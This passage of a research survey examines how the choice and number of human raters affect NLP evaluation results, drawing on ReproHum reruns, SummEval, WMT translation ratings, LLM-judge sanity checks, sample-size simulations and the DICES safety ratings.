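The scores depended on the raters about as much as on the systems. The two authors gave the best system, August and colleagues', half a point more than the students did, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. Within each pair of raters, that system beat GeDi by about 0.5 standard deviations. If the students had rated only August and colleagues' system and the authors only GeDi, GeDi would have scored higher, 3.23 to 3.12. The ranking held because every rater scored every system. Both pairs gave DExperts almost the same score, so the authors were not equally generous to all three systems, and subtracting each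 rater's average would not have removed the difference between the pairs.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish three things a rerun might reproduce: the conclusion about which system is better, the average scores, and the size of the gap between systems. Their official rerun reproduced only the conclusion, which they consider the most important of the three for ReproHum. They attribute this to the systems differing so much that their order was clear despite noisy ratings. The extra raters are weaker evidence than eight outsiders would have been, because they co-authored the rerun and presumably knew the published result.

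The raters' comments help explain why they differed. One system defined "etchplain" as "See etchplain." One rater marked this down as cheating, while others gave it full marks because nothing was wrong with the language. Another rater called a medical definition very fluent despite not understanding its terms. In the other laboratory, one of the two raters counted factual errors against fluency. Li and colleagues believe this would not have happened in the original study, where a separate task covered facts. Repeating one criterion on its own, as ReproHum does, may therefore change how raters understand it.

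### Changing the pool, the time and the definition

Dinkar and colleagues ran three variations on Liu and colleagues' fluency study, each testing a different possible reason why its results had not been reproduced. One recruited a broader range of people to test whether the result depended on who was recruited. Another asked the same people again later to test how stable each person's answers were, since two panels are unlikely to agree more than people agree with themselves. The third changed the definition of fluency to test the effect of the wording. The team attributed the failure to reproduce the results to too few ratings and a possibly ambiguous question, so a larger panel alone might not be enough.

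The other laboratory's rerun of this study shows how a panel's habits can change the verdict even when its preferences change little. In *ReproHum #0927-3*, González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) had 90 people compare text from DExperts with text from each of four other systems. The table gives the percentage of answers that rated DExperts more fluent, the two systems equal, or the other system more fluent.

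| Other system | Original (DExperts / equal / other) | Rerun (DExperts / equal / other) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| DAPT | 26 / 39 / 35 | 30 / 29 / 41 |
| PPLM | 37 / 33 / 31 | 39 / 28 / 33 |
| GeDi | 36 / 35 / 28 | 36 / 29 / 35 |

This panel answered "equal" less often than the original one, and the panel in Dinkar and colleagues' rerun did so even less often. All three panels compared the same pairs of texts, so the share of ties must depend partly on the panel. If the most frequent answer decides the ranking, fewer ties are enough to overturn the first two comparisons. But the gap between DExperts' share and the other system's changed noticeably only for GeDi, where DExperts' lead fell from 8 points to 1. Its lead over GPT-2 went from 0 to 2 points, its deficit against DAPT went from 9 to 11, and its lead over PPLM stayed at 6.

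When González-Corbelle and colleagues asked the new raters which text stayed closer to the topic, they chose "equal" 34% to 41% of the time, compared with 37% to 43% in the original study, so they were not more decisive about everything. The laboratory had also moved from Amazon Mechanical Turk to the recruitment platform Prolific, and accepted people from Britain and Australia as well as the United States and Canada. Any of these changes could have affected how people used the "equal" option for fluency.

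### Experts and crowdworkers on 1,600 summaries

All of these panels consisted of broadly similar people. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared two very different groups. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the facts in the article, fluency, and relevance. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation and the third had written a senior thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from the United States, Britain and Australia, had each completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and earned an average of $12 an hour.

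Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' scores and the crowdworkers' scores for each summary and found a correlation close to zero between the two. In one example, a summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover has a sentence ending in "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for factual consistency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The crowdworkers may have treated the repetition as partly a factual problem.

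Inter-rater agreement did not indicate this. Alpha was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts after their first round of scoring. In a second round, the experts could see one another's scores and reconsidered any of their own that were more than two points from a colleague's, which raised their alpha to 0.71.

Researchers have since mostly used the experts' scores. Fabbri and colleagues also used them to test automatic metrics, to avoid possible quality problems in the crowdsourced ratings. *HaRiM+* (2022), which introduces another metric, leaves out the crowdworkers' scores and cites earlier papers that did the same. The correlations with human judgement that such papers report on these summaries are therefore based on the scores of three experts.

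### What the crowdworkers' scores track

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used the same two panels to test Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, as a judge in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest version had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A researcher with ratings from only one panel would have concluded that the judge was either fairly good or useless, depending on the panel.

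The model agreed poorly with the crowdworkers, but not because it was a weak judge. As model size increased, correlation with the experts rose unevenly from 0.13 to 0.55, while average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the largest model's did.

Random noise among the crowdworkers does not explain the result either. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. On relevance, this was slightly higher than the equivalent figure for the experts. Correcting for noise within each panel, as Wong and colleagues did for emotion labels, makes almost no difference. For coherence, it raises the correlation between the two panels from 0.04 to about 0.05.

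To find out what each panel's scores reflected, Narayanan divided up their variance. Group the 1,600 summaries by the system that wrote them. Write m for the overall average score, m_g for the average of group g, n_g for the number of summaries in that group, and x_i for the score of each summary. The share of variance that the grouping explains is

η² = Σ n_g (m_g − m)² / Σ (x_i − m)²

η² is 1 if each system's summaries all have the same score and the systems differ, and 0 if all systems have the same average. Some differences between averages always arise by chance, so η² would average 15/1,599, or 0.9%, even if the labels of the 16 systems were shuffled. Grouping by the 100 articles instead gives a chance value of 99/1,599, or 6.2%.

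| | Experts | Crowdworkers | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the system | 18–34% | 0.6–1.2% | 0.9% |
| Explained by the article | 5–23% | 11–16% | 6.2% |

Across the four criteria, the crowdworkers' scores varied somewhat with the article being summarized, but they varied with the system that wrote the summary no more than expected by chance. A ranking of the 16 systems based on these scores would therefore be close to arbitrary, even though the panel is internally consistent. This fits a comparison in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), where individual experts agreed much more than individual crowdworkers on how to rank the systems for relevance.

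The cause is still unknown. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that crowdworkers had formed one overall impression and applied it to all four criteria. There is some sign of this, but it can't be the main reason, because the crowdworkers' overall scores also correlated at only 0.07 with the experts'. Narayanan also ruled out a preference for longer or shorter summaries.

The source article explains only a small part of the crowdworkers' agreement. They must also have agreed about differences between summaries of the same article, but in ways unrelated to the system, the length or the experts' opinion. This is odd, since some systems wrote much worse summaries than others by the experts' scores. A clerical error would produce the same pattern. If the crowdworkers' scores had been attached to the wrong summaries of the same article, the five scores for each summary would still match one another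 and still vary by article, but they would not vary by system. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but none of Narayanan's checks would detect it.

Narayanan warns against concluding that crowdworkers are worse raters, because the two panels also followed different procedures. Only the experts had a second round, and they could see one another's scores. This difference alone seems unlikely to have created the gap, since it mainly affected scores far from a colleague's. Comparing the experts' first-round scores with the crowdworkers' scores in the same way could help settle the question.

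Few other datasets allow this comparison. Of 13 that Narayanan examined, only SummEval had two identifiable groups of raters, separate scores from each group for the same individual outputs, and several systems to compare. Two of the others, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, keep only the three ratings that agree most out of up to five, which makes raters look more consistent than they were. If a dataset contains only a single score merged from everyone's ratings, nobody can check whether the groups disagreed.

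### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation provides an earlier and larger case. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had new raters judge translations from WMT 2020, an annual competition. Each of the two language pairs had ten sets of translations, some by machines and some by people. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored them sentence by sentence on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the surrounding text in view. A separate group of professionals marked every error. Each major error counted 5 points against a translation, and each minor error usually counted 1.

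These three sets of scores show how changing the raters compares with changing the method. The table shows how many of the 45 pairwise rankings in each language pair were the same.

| Comparison | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers and professionals, same scale | 42 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Two groups of professionals, different methods | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The two groups of professionals shared no members and worked in different ways, but they agreed on 88 of 90 rankings. Each group had only six people, though there were well over a thousand sentences, each with three ratings. Crowdworkers and professionals agreed on only 69 of 90 rankings, despite using the same scale. For Chinese to English, their agreement was not far above what noise would produce.

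Part of this difference is probably chance. The crowdworkers rated nearly everything as good and gave only one rating per sentence. For Chinese to English, their ten averages were all between 4.83 and 5.11, so small random errors could change the order. The professionals' averages ranged from 3.89 to 4.34. The difference in spread was much greater for English to German, where the professionals' averages covered 1.84 points and the crowdworkers' only 0.46.

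The choice of raters also affected whether machines appeared to match people. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh. For English to German, they ranked two machine systems above a human translation that was deliberately rephrased as freely as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had already questioned the use of bilingual crowdworkers in the evaluation behind a 2018 claim that a Chinese-English system had reached human parity.

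The official WMT results differed even more from the professionals' ratings. For Chinese to English, the correlation between the two was negative, and the human translation came last in the WMT ranking. But the two evaluations differed in more than their raters, because the WMT crowdworkers saw a reference translation instead of the Chinese original.

Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error counts as the standard for judging the other methods. This is easier to defend for translation than for many other tasks. Professionals know both languages and can point to the wrong words, and two separate groups of them reached almost the same ranking. For a criterion such as a summary's relevance, there may be less reason to prefer experts' opinions to ordinary readers'.

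### LLM judges as a check on reruns

When two reruns of the same study contradict each other, a third panel could help show which is unusual, but it would take time and money. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, used LLM judges instead. They chose three studies from the 2023 and 2024 rounds in which one rerun had come close to the original and the other had not. One of these, on basketball reports, had three quality criteria, each counted as a separate experiment, which made five experiments.

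The researchers replaced each human rater with a different language model, so an experiment with three raters per item used a group of three models. The models received the text of the original rating form with as few changes as possible. Each model answered three times with different random seeds. The researchers averaged the answers, then calculated the systems' scores as in the original study. They formed 12 groups from eight openly available models and computed Pearson's correlation between each group's scores and those of each human panel.

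| Experiment | Systems | Original | Rerun close to the original | Contradictory rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, coverage | 3 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Meeting summaries, informativeness | 7 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| Basketball, coherence | 5 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| Basketball, conciseness | 5 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
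| Basketball, grammar | 5 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

In every experiment, all the groups of models agreed much more closely with the original and the closer rerun than with the contradictory one. Huidrom and Belz conclude that researchers can use LLM judges in this way if at least two comparable human evaluations strongly disagree, several different models or groups of models repeat the evaluation, and all the models or groups strongly agree with each other and with one side while strongly disagreeing with the other.

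The correlations are less decisive than they look. The fact-checking experiment had only three systems, and one group of models separated the top two by 0.01 of a rank. In the meeting experiment, human-written summaries scored far above all six automatic systems in the original study and with every group of models, which by itself produces a high correlation. Without those summaries, the published averages correlate with the original at only about 0.2 to 0.6. Each group is still closer to the original than to the contradictory rerun, but the models support the original order of the automatic systems much less strongly.

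Huidrom and Belz also guess at what went wrong from the pattern of disagreement. They think a correlation near zero, as in the meeting experiment, suggests that a coding error separated the scores from their texts. For the negative correlations in the basketball experiments, they suggest that someone accidentally reversed the signs of the scores. This second explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well, because reversing the signs for coherence would move the template program from first to last, as in the original, but leave the human-written reports in third place, behind two neural systems. The raters may instead have really liked the template program's plain, regular reports.

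### Three disputed results from 2025

Belz and colleagues included LLM checks in the 2025 ReproNLP round and applied them to three studies. Two of these studies had only one rerun, so the team used the LLM results to decide between that rerun and the original.

The clearest result was for August and colleagues' study of factual errors in scientific definitions.

| System | Original | Rerun | LLM judges |
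|---|---|---|---|
| August and colleagues' own | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 85% |

The models' rankings matched all three of the original rankings but only one of the rerun's. LLM judges may be relatively well suited to this task, because a definition's correctness doesn't depend on the reader, and a model may have more of the relevant scientific knowledge than either pair of raters. The agreement with the original rankings suggests that the systems do differ and that the new raters failed to detect it.

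When models repeated Gu and colleagues' comparison of two summarisers, they ranked MemSum above NeuSum, as the raters in the original study and the first rerun had. Belz and colleagues count this as an answer. But the models' average ranks were 1.33 for MemSum and 1.35 for NeuSum, a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.19 in the original study. This could equally reasonably be read as a sign that the two systems are about level, in which case neither rerun needs explaining.

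The models' scores did not settle which human panel was right about Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences. They matched 10 of 15 rankings from the original evaluation and 9 of 15 from the rerun. They correlated more strongly with the original scores, at 0.70 against 0.33, but were closer to the rerun by CV*, at 16 against 34. The models ranked the paraphrase system second, while the original raters had ranked it first and the new raters last. Belz and colleagues suggest that both human panels' results may be inaccurate.

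### Agreement with a pool or with the truth

Huidrom and Belz argue that a panel of three or four people can be unrepresentative by chance, whereas a language model has learned from so much text that its ratings should be closer to those of the whole population. Their other paper, *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025), offers some support. On descriptions generated from structured data, individual raters had an average correlation of about 0.69 with the combined human scores. Groups of three models given the original human instructions reached 0.93 to 0.97 on three content criteria, but only 0.76 to 0.78 on fluency and text structure. That lower correlation may be why grammar gave the weakest result in the basketball experiments.

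Agreement between models and a panel is hard to interpret because the models may resemble some groups of raters more than others. The people who wrote a model's training text are not a random sample of possible raters, and developers adjust models further using the judgements of particular groups. If the models reflect the outlook of one group, their agreement with a panel shows that the panel resembles that group, not that the panel is right.

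SummEval shows how this could mislead. If its two panels had been contradictory reruns of one study, most sizes of Qwen2.5 would have clearly matched the experts' scores better than the crowdworkers', especially the larger sizes, and the crowdworkers would have looked like the faulty panel. That conclusion would be correct if a clerical error had scrambled the crowdworkers' scores. But if the crowdworkers had been responding consistently to something the experts ignored, the result would show only that the models judge summaries more like experts do. Freitag and colleagues found a similar tendency in older technology, with most automatic translation metrics matching the professionals' error counts better than the official WMT ratings did.

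Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Three of the eight that Huidrom and Belz used are versions of Meta's Llama, and two are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. The nine groups in the meeting experiment were different combinations of six models. Suppose that five models each support the better of two studies 80% of the time, and that both studies were equally likely to be the better one. If the models make mistakes independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict is right are about 1,000 to 1. If they always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 4 to 1, the same as for a single model. These experiments don't show where between those two figures the true odds fall.

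The objection matters less when both panels come from the same pool, because a model that resembles that pool can help identify an unusual panel or a mix-up in the data even if the pool as a whole has poor judgement. It matters more for a study such as Reif and colleagues', where the original raters were professionals and the new ones crowdworkers, because an LLM judge may simply agree more with the kind of rater it resembles.

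Huidrom and Belz say that they tested the method with few models and tasks and can't generalise beyond them. Besides their warning about outliers, Belz and colleagues treat the models' support only as making one result more likely.

None of the disputes had a known answer to test the method against. In all five of the original experiments, the models agreed with two human panels and disagreed with the third, so a simple majority vote would have given the same result. A stronger test would apply the check to studies in which researchers had deliberately scrambled some scores, or to disputes that a much larger human panel later resolved. That larger panel would have to include more than one kind of rater to show whether the models were right or just judged like one kind of rater.

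## Simulations of how many raters a stable verdict needs

The reruns suggest that small panels give unstable verdicts, but there are too few reruns to show how many raters would be enough. Simulations can help because researchers set the true difference between two systems and count how often a panel of a given size finds it.

### A simple model of panel noise

Suppose K raters each judge the same N items from systems A and B. For each rater, take the average score for A minus the average score for B. Raters differ in how much they personally favour A, and s_r is the standard deviation of that preference. The remaining variation, from one judgement to the next, has a standard deviation of s_e. If researchers kept recruiting new panels, the variance of the measured gap between the systems would be

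variance = s_r² / K + s_e² / (NK)

Adding items reduces only the second term, because each rater's preference carries over from one item to the next. A rater's general strictness cancels out because each rater scores both systems.

In an invented example, the rater pool as a whole prefers A by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, with a rater spread of 0.4 and a residual spread of 1. With three raters and 100 items, the variance of the measured gap is 0.16/3 + 1/300, or about 0.057. The standard deviation is 0.24, which is larger than the true gap. If measured gaps follow a normal distribution, such a panel puts B ahead 20% of the time.

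| Raters | Items per rater | Comparisons of A with B | Panels with the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 19% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 1.6% |

Increasing the number of raters tenfold almost eliminates the error, while doing the same with items barely reduces it. The design in the last row requires no more judgements than the one in the first.

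These spreads are close to those that Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated from several large datasets with many raters in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In the setting they consider typical, the rater spread is equivalent to 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the residual spread of a single rating to 1.04 points. The residual spread for a difference between two ratings would be closer to 1.5, but this matters little when the rater term is so much larger.

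### A leaderboard from three raters

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found the same problem in their own benchmark. Eight language models each chose one to five emojis to express the emotion of a sentence. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated every model's choices for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The published variances imply that the gap between two models has a rater spread of about 0.37 and a residual spread of about 1.13, similar to the invented example. The best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart.

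The usual test averages the three raters' scores for each sentence and treats the sentences as the sample. It found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treated the raters as the sample found none. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last. Some of this variation reflected real differences in the raters' tastes. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no clear preference for longer answers.

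Sadab and Sakhawat also calculated how reliably the averages separate the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study scored 0.34. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 is probably too low, because the calculation appears to treat the observed differences between the models as real, although they are no larger than rater noise alone would produce.

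### What 75% agreement implies

About 75% of the original rankings held in the ReproHum reruns. If the original and new panels are equally reliable, each finds the rater pool's true order 75% to 85% of the time. The figure is 75% if half the pairs of systems are toss-ups and the rest are certain, and 85% if all pairs are equally hard.

A more realistic assumption than either is that true gaps follow a normal distribution around zero, with many small ones and a few large ones, and that the noise is the same for every pair. Panels that agree 75% of the time are then right about 82% of the time. The model also predicts how often larger panels would agree, because both terms of the variance are inversely proportional to K. Doubling the number of raters in both studies would raise agreement to about 81%, and reaching 90% would take eight times the original number.

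These figures assume that the two panels are independent and come from one pool, with no ties. The reruns often break these assumptions. Ties account for 12 of the 38 lost rankings, and the new raters of Reif and colleagues' rewritten sentences were crowdworkers instead of professionals. When pools differ, some of the disagreement reflects real differences between them, and each panel may represent its own pool better than the calculation suggests.

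### Significance tests that ignore the raters

A panel ranks systems correctly much more often than it finds a statistically significant difference between them. In the invented example, three raters with 100 items put A ahead 80% of the time, but the lead would be significant only about 13% of the time, even if researchers knew the exact size of the noise. With 30 raters, the lead would be significant 76% of the time, slightly below the 80% that researchers usually aim for.

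Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations from the 2019 EMNLP conference and simulated the most common design, three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between raters, this design could reliably detect one system's lead over another only if the lead was at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent raters, reliably detecting a lead of 0.2 points on 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

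A test can also find a difference that doesn't exist. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated summarisers that were equally good by construction, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. A test at the usual 5% level should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Two standard tests did so about 40% of the time when the same three raters judged everything, and still about 8% of the time when 60 raters shared the work. Both tests treat judgements by the same person as independent, so a significant result from three raters is weak evidence unless the analysis allows for differences between raters.

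### Splitting a fixed budget

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have simulated a slightly different kind of evaluation, in which raters and two systems answer the same question about each item, such as whether a comment is toxic. The better system is the one whose answers are closer to the raters'. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to ratings of summaries or translations, although the choice between more items and more raters is similar.

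Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built the first simulator in this series. It generates 1,000 items with five human responses each. System A's answers come from the same distribution as the raters', and system B's are shifted by a controlled amount. Because the simulator can produce thousands of test sets, it gives the true p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference if the systems were equally good. Wein and colleagues compared this with estimates from a single test set. For a small shift, the best estimate that used one fixed response per item was off by 0.063, more than the 0.05 significance threshold. Resampling the items and keeping all five responses reduced the error to 0.002.

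*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) fitted the simulator to real datasets and varied the number of ratings. For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were too few. With 1,000 items, a significant difference in mean absolute error (the average distance between a system's answers and the raters') required at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. For a fixed budget, it was sometimes better to collect as many as 100 ratings per item. The exception was "wins", the number of items on which a system came closer than its rival, which benefited more from additional items. Small changes in an item's average rating alter the mean error but rarely change which system is closer.

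Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. They fitted their simulations to several datasets, including DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result when noise made up 30% of system B's response probabilities, with the number of ratings per item in parentheses.

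| Data | Comparing the most common answers | Comparing the full range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

When only the most common answer counts, collecting more ratings per item can make it harder to tell two systems apart. With many ratings per item, system B's noise rarely changes the most common answer, so B looks like system A. In one toxicity simulation with 2,500 ratings, A scored higher than B in 86% of runs with one rating for each of 2,500 comments, but in only 65% with ten ratings for each of 250. Comparing the full range of answers requires more ratings per item, since one or two can't show whether people are split 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

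Two of the researchers, Korn and Welty, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that one to five ratings per item are often too few and more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well. *Forest vs Tree* traces the habit of collecting three to five ratings per item to research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation.

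The total of 1,000 is probably optimistic for real systems. In the DICES simulation, 500 ratings at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. That is enough when noise affects system B on every item, but a real chatbot may be safe on most topics and fail badly on one that isn't among the six. Each simulated system also gave as many answers per item as the raters did, so the benefit of more ratings comes partly from the extra answers. The team has not yet tested its recommendations on newly collected ratings.

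### Following each rater across items

These simulations drew every response separately, so they left out the persistent personal preferences that dominate the variance model. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues added them by resampling real ratings that came with rater identities. They used bootstrapping, which builds new datasets by drawing at random from an existing one, with the same entry allowed to appear more than once. They compared three schemes:

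- **One panel:** draw the items, then draw one set of raters and use their ratings for every item. This requires data in which everyone rated everything, as in DICES.
- **Fresh raters:** draw the items, then draw raters separately for each item from among those who rated it. This loses track of each person's habits.
- **Batch panels:** draw batches of items, then items within each batch, then one set of raters for each batch. This fits the toxicity data, in which the same people rated 20 comments at a time.

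The next table again gives the smallest sufficient budget, this time after the researchers randomly altered 30% of system B's responses. Ratings per item are in parentheses. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the raters'. Recall is the share of items with a given label that the system labels correctly, averaged over the labels. KL divergence measures how far a system's distribution of answers is from the raters'.

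| Measure | DICES, fresh raters | DICES, one panel | Toxicity, fresh raters | Toxicity, batch panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 500 (4) | 2,500 (4) |
| Recall | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (100) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (40) |

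On the toxicity data, keeping raters together raised the necessary budget fivefold for four of the eight measures that Pandita and colleagues tested, and at least doubled it for the others. They tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true value of the fivefold increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

On DICES, seven of the eight measures reached significance at the same budget with one panel as with fresh raters. The eighth, how often a label is correct when the system uses it, reached significance with 50,000 ratings from fresh raters but not at any tested budget with one panel. Even where the budget didn't change, the evidence was often weaker with one panel. For accuracy with 5,000 ratings, the p-value rose from 0.019 with fresh raters to 0.045 with one panel, which is only just significant. Mean absolute error needed 100 ratings per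 item instead of 40, and 100 was the most the researchers tried. The effect was larger for subtler differences. When the researchers altered only 20% of system B's responses, accuracy reached significance with 25,000 ratings from fresh raters, but not with 50,000 from one panel.

The toxicity data have only about five raters per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 is made by resampling the same few people. The toxicity results are therefore good evidence that ignoring rater identity makes a study look too precise, but weaker evidence of how many different raters a study needs.

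### When more items help more

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that for the same total number of ratings, collecting one rating per translation gives more stable rankings than collecting two ratings for half as many documents. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, with three translators per document. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another.

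One likely reason is that these professionals had similar overall preferences. Pairs of English-Chinese raters ranked the systems very differently on single documents (average Kendall's tau of 0.29) but much more similarly across all the documents they shared (0.85), so most of their disagreement averaged out with more documents. In the variance model, the rater term becomes the larger one once each rater has judged more than s_e²/s_r² items. This threshold is about six items in the invented example, but it would be 400 if the rater spread were 0.05 instead of 0.4.

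The other reason is that fewer ratings per item need not mean fewer raters. The simulated translation studies used the same six or seven translators whether each translation received one rating or two. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgements, a study always had more power if each rater judged different documents than if several raters judged the same ones. In the invented example, 30 raters who judge ten items each get the order wrong 1.6% of the time, whether they all judge the same ten items or 300 different ones. But 300 items give a much better picture of the systems.

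The total number of raters matters more than the number of ratings per item for ranking systems by their average scores. Each rater should judge all the systems on the items they receive. In the English-German translation data, doing so about doubled the chance of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations without this rule. Measuring inter-rater agreement or the range of opinion about an item still requires several ratings per item. Steen and Markert consider the statistically ideal design, with one document per rater, unrealistic because recruiting and training more people costs money.

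### Raters from another pool

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what its own pool thinks. Suppose crowdworkers prefer system A by 0.2 points on average and professionals prefer system B by the same amount. With the spreads from the invented example, a panel of 30 raters from either pool, judging 100 items, would put that pool's preferred system ahead more than 99% of the time. Recruiting 300 crowdworkers would only make the result in favor of A more certain.

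For a claim about people in general, the variance model needs another term. If s_p is the standard deviation of average preferences between pools, and a study recruits K raters in total, divided equally among M randomly chosen pools, then

variance = s_p² / M + s_r² / K + s_e² / (NK)

With one pool, the first term stays the same however large K becomes. Researchers cannot estimate s_p from that pool's ratings, so they cannot calculate how much uncertainty they have left out. The term can be large. In Freitag and colleagues' translation study, crowdworkers and professionals using the same scale agreed on only 27 of 45 Chinese-English rankings.

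Homan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests estimate only the error from using a limited sample, not the bias from sampling unrepresentative people. Bootstrapping has the same limit, since every simulated DICES panel is drawn from the same 123 people. Pandita and colleagues leave for future work the question of how many raters and items are needed to compare demographic groups.

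## Safety ratings from different groups of people

The choice of rater pool may matter more for safety than for fluency, because people from different backgrounds can disagree about what is harmful. The coordinated reruns provide almost no evidence on this. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, the criterion closest to safety came from a study by Gabriel and colleagues, in which raters judged whether computer-written reactions to news headlines were socially acceptable. Belz and Thomson report that the original raters found 75.3%, 74.7% and 74.7% of the three systems' texts acceptable, compared with 68.7%, 68.3% and 65.3% in the rerun. Two of the three pairwise rankings held, and the third had been a tie. The systems' original scores were too close for the rerun to show much about whether new raters would recognise the safer one. Liu and colleagues built DExperts partly to stop language models from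 producing toxic text, but ReproHum selected only its fluency ratings for a rerun.

Better evidence comes from datasets in which many people judged the same items. Researchers use such ratings to support three kinds of claim:

- This output is unsafe.
- This model is unsafe x% of the time.
- Model A is safer than model B.

Whether an output is rated safe depends directly on who rates it. The percentage of outputs flagged as unsafe can stay the same even if two panels disagree about individual outputs, as long as each panel flags about the same number of outputs that the other passes. A comparison of two models can hold even if one panel is generally stricter, as long as every rater judges both models. Most of the available datasets test only verdicts on single outputs.

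### Verdicts on single outputs

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In one set, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations, which received 60 to 70 ratings each. The form for the smaller set had 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating. After the researchers removed 19 unreliable raters, 33% of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

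In a conversation reported in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. If these shares held in the wider population, a majority of an all-White panel of five would call the reply unsafe 25% of the time, compared with 84% for an all-Black panel. The history of lynching makes such a difference plausible. But Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone could produce a gap this wide in a few of the 350 conversations.

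Differences between the groups' average ratings are harder to find. Homan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both sets that gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but the two together did. They estimated that East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, and that South Asian women were more likely than White men to call it unsafe. They also report a strong effect of age, but they write in one place that older raters chose "safe" less often and in another that older raters chose "unsafe" less often.

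Groups can also differ in how much their members agree with one another. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measure this with a group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

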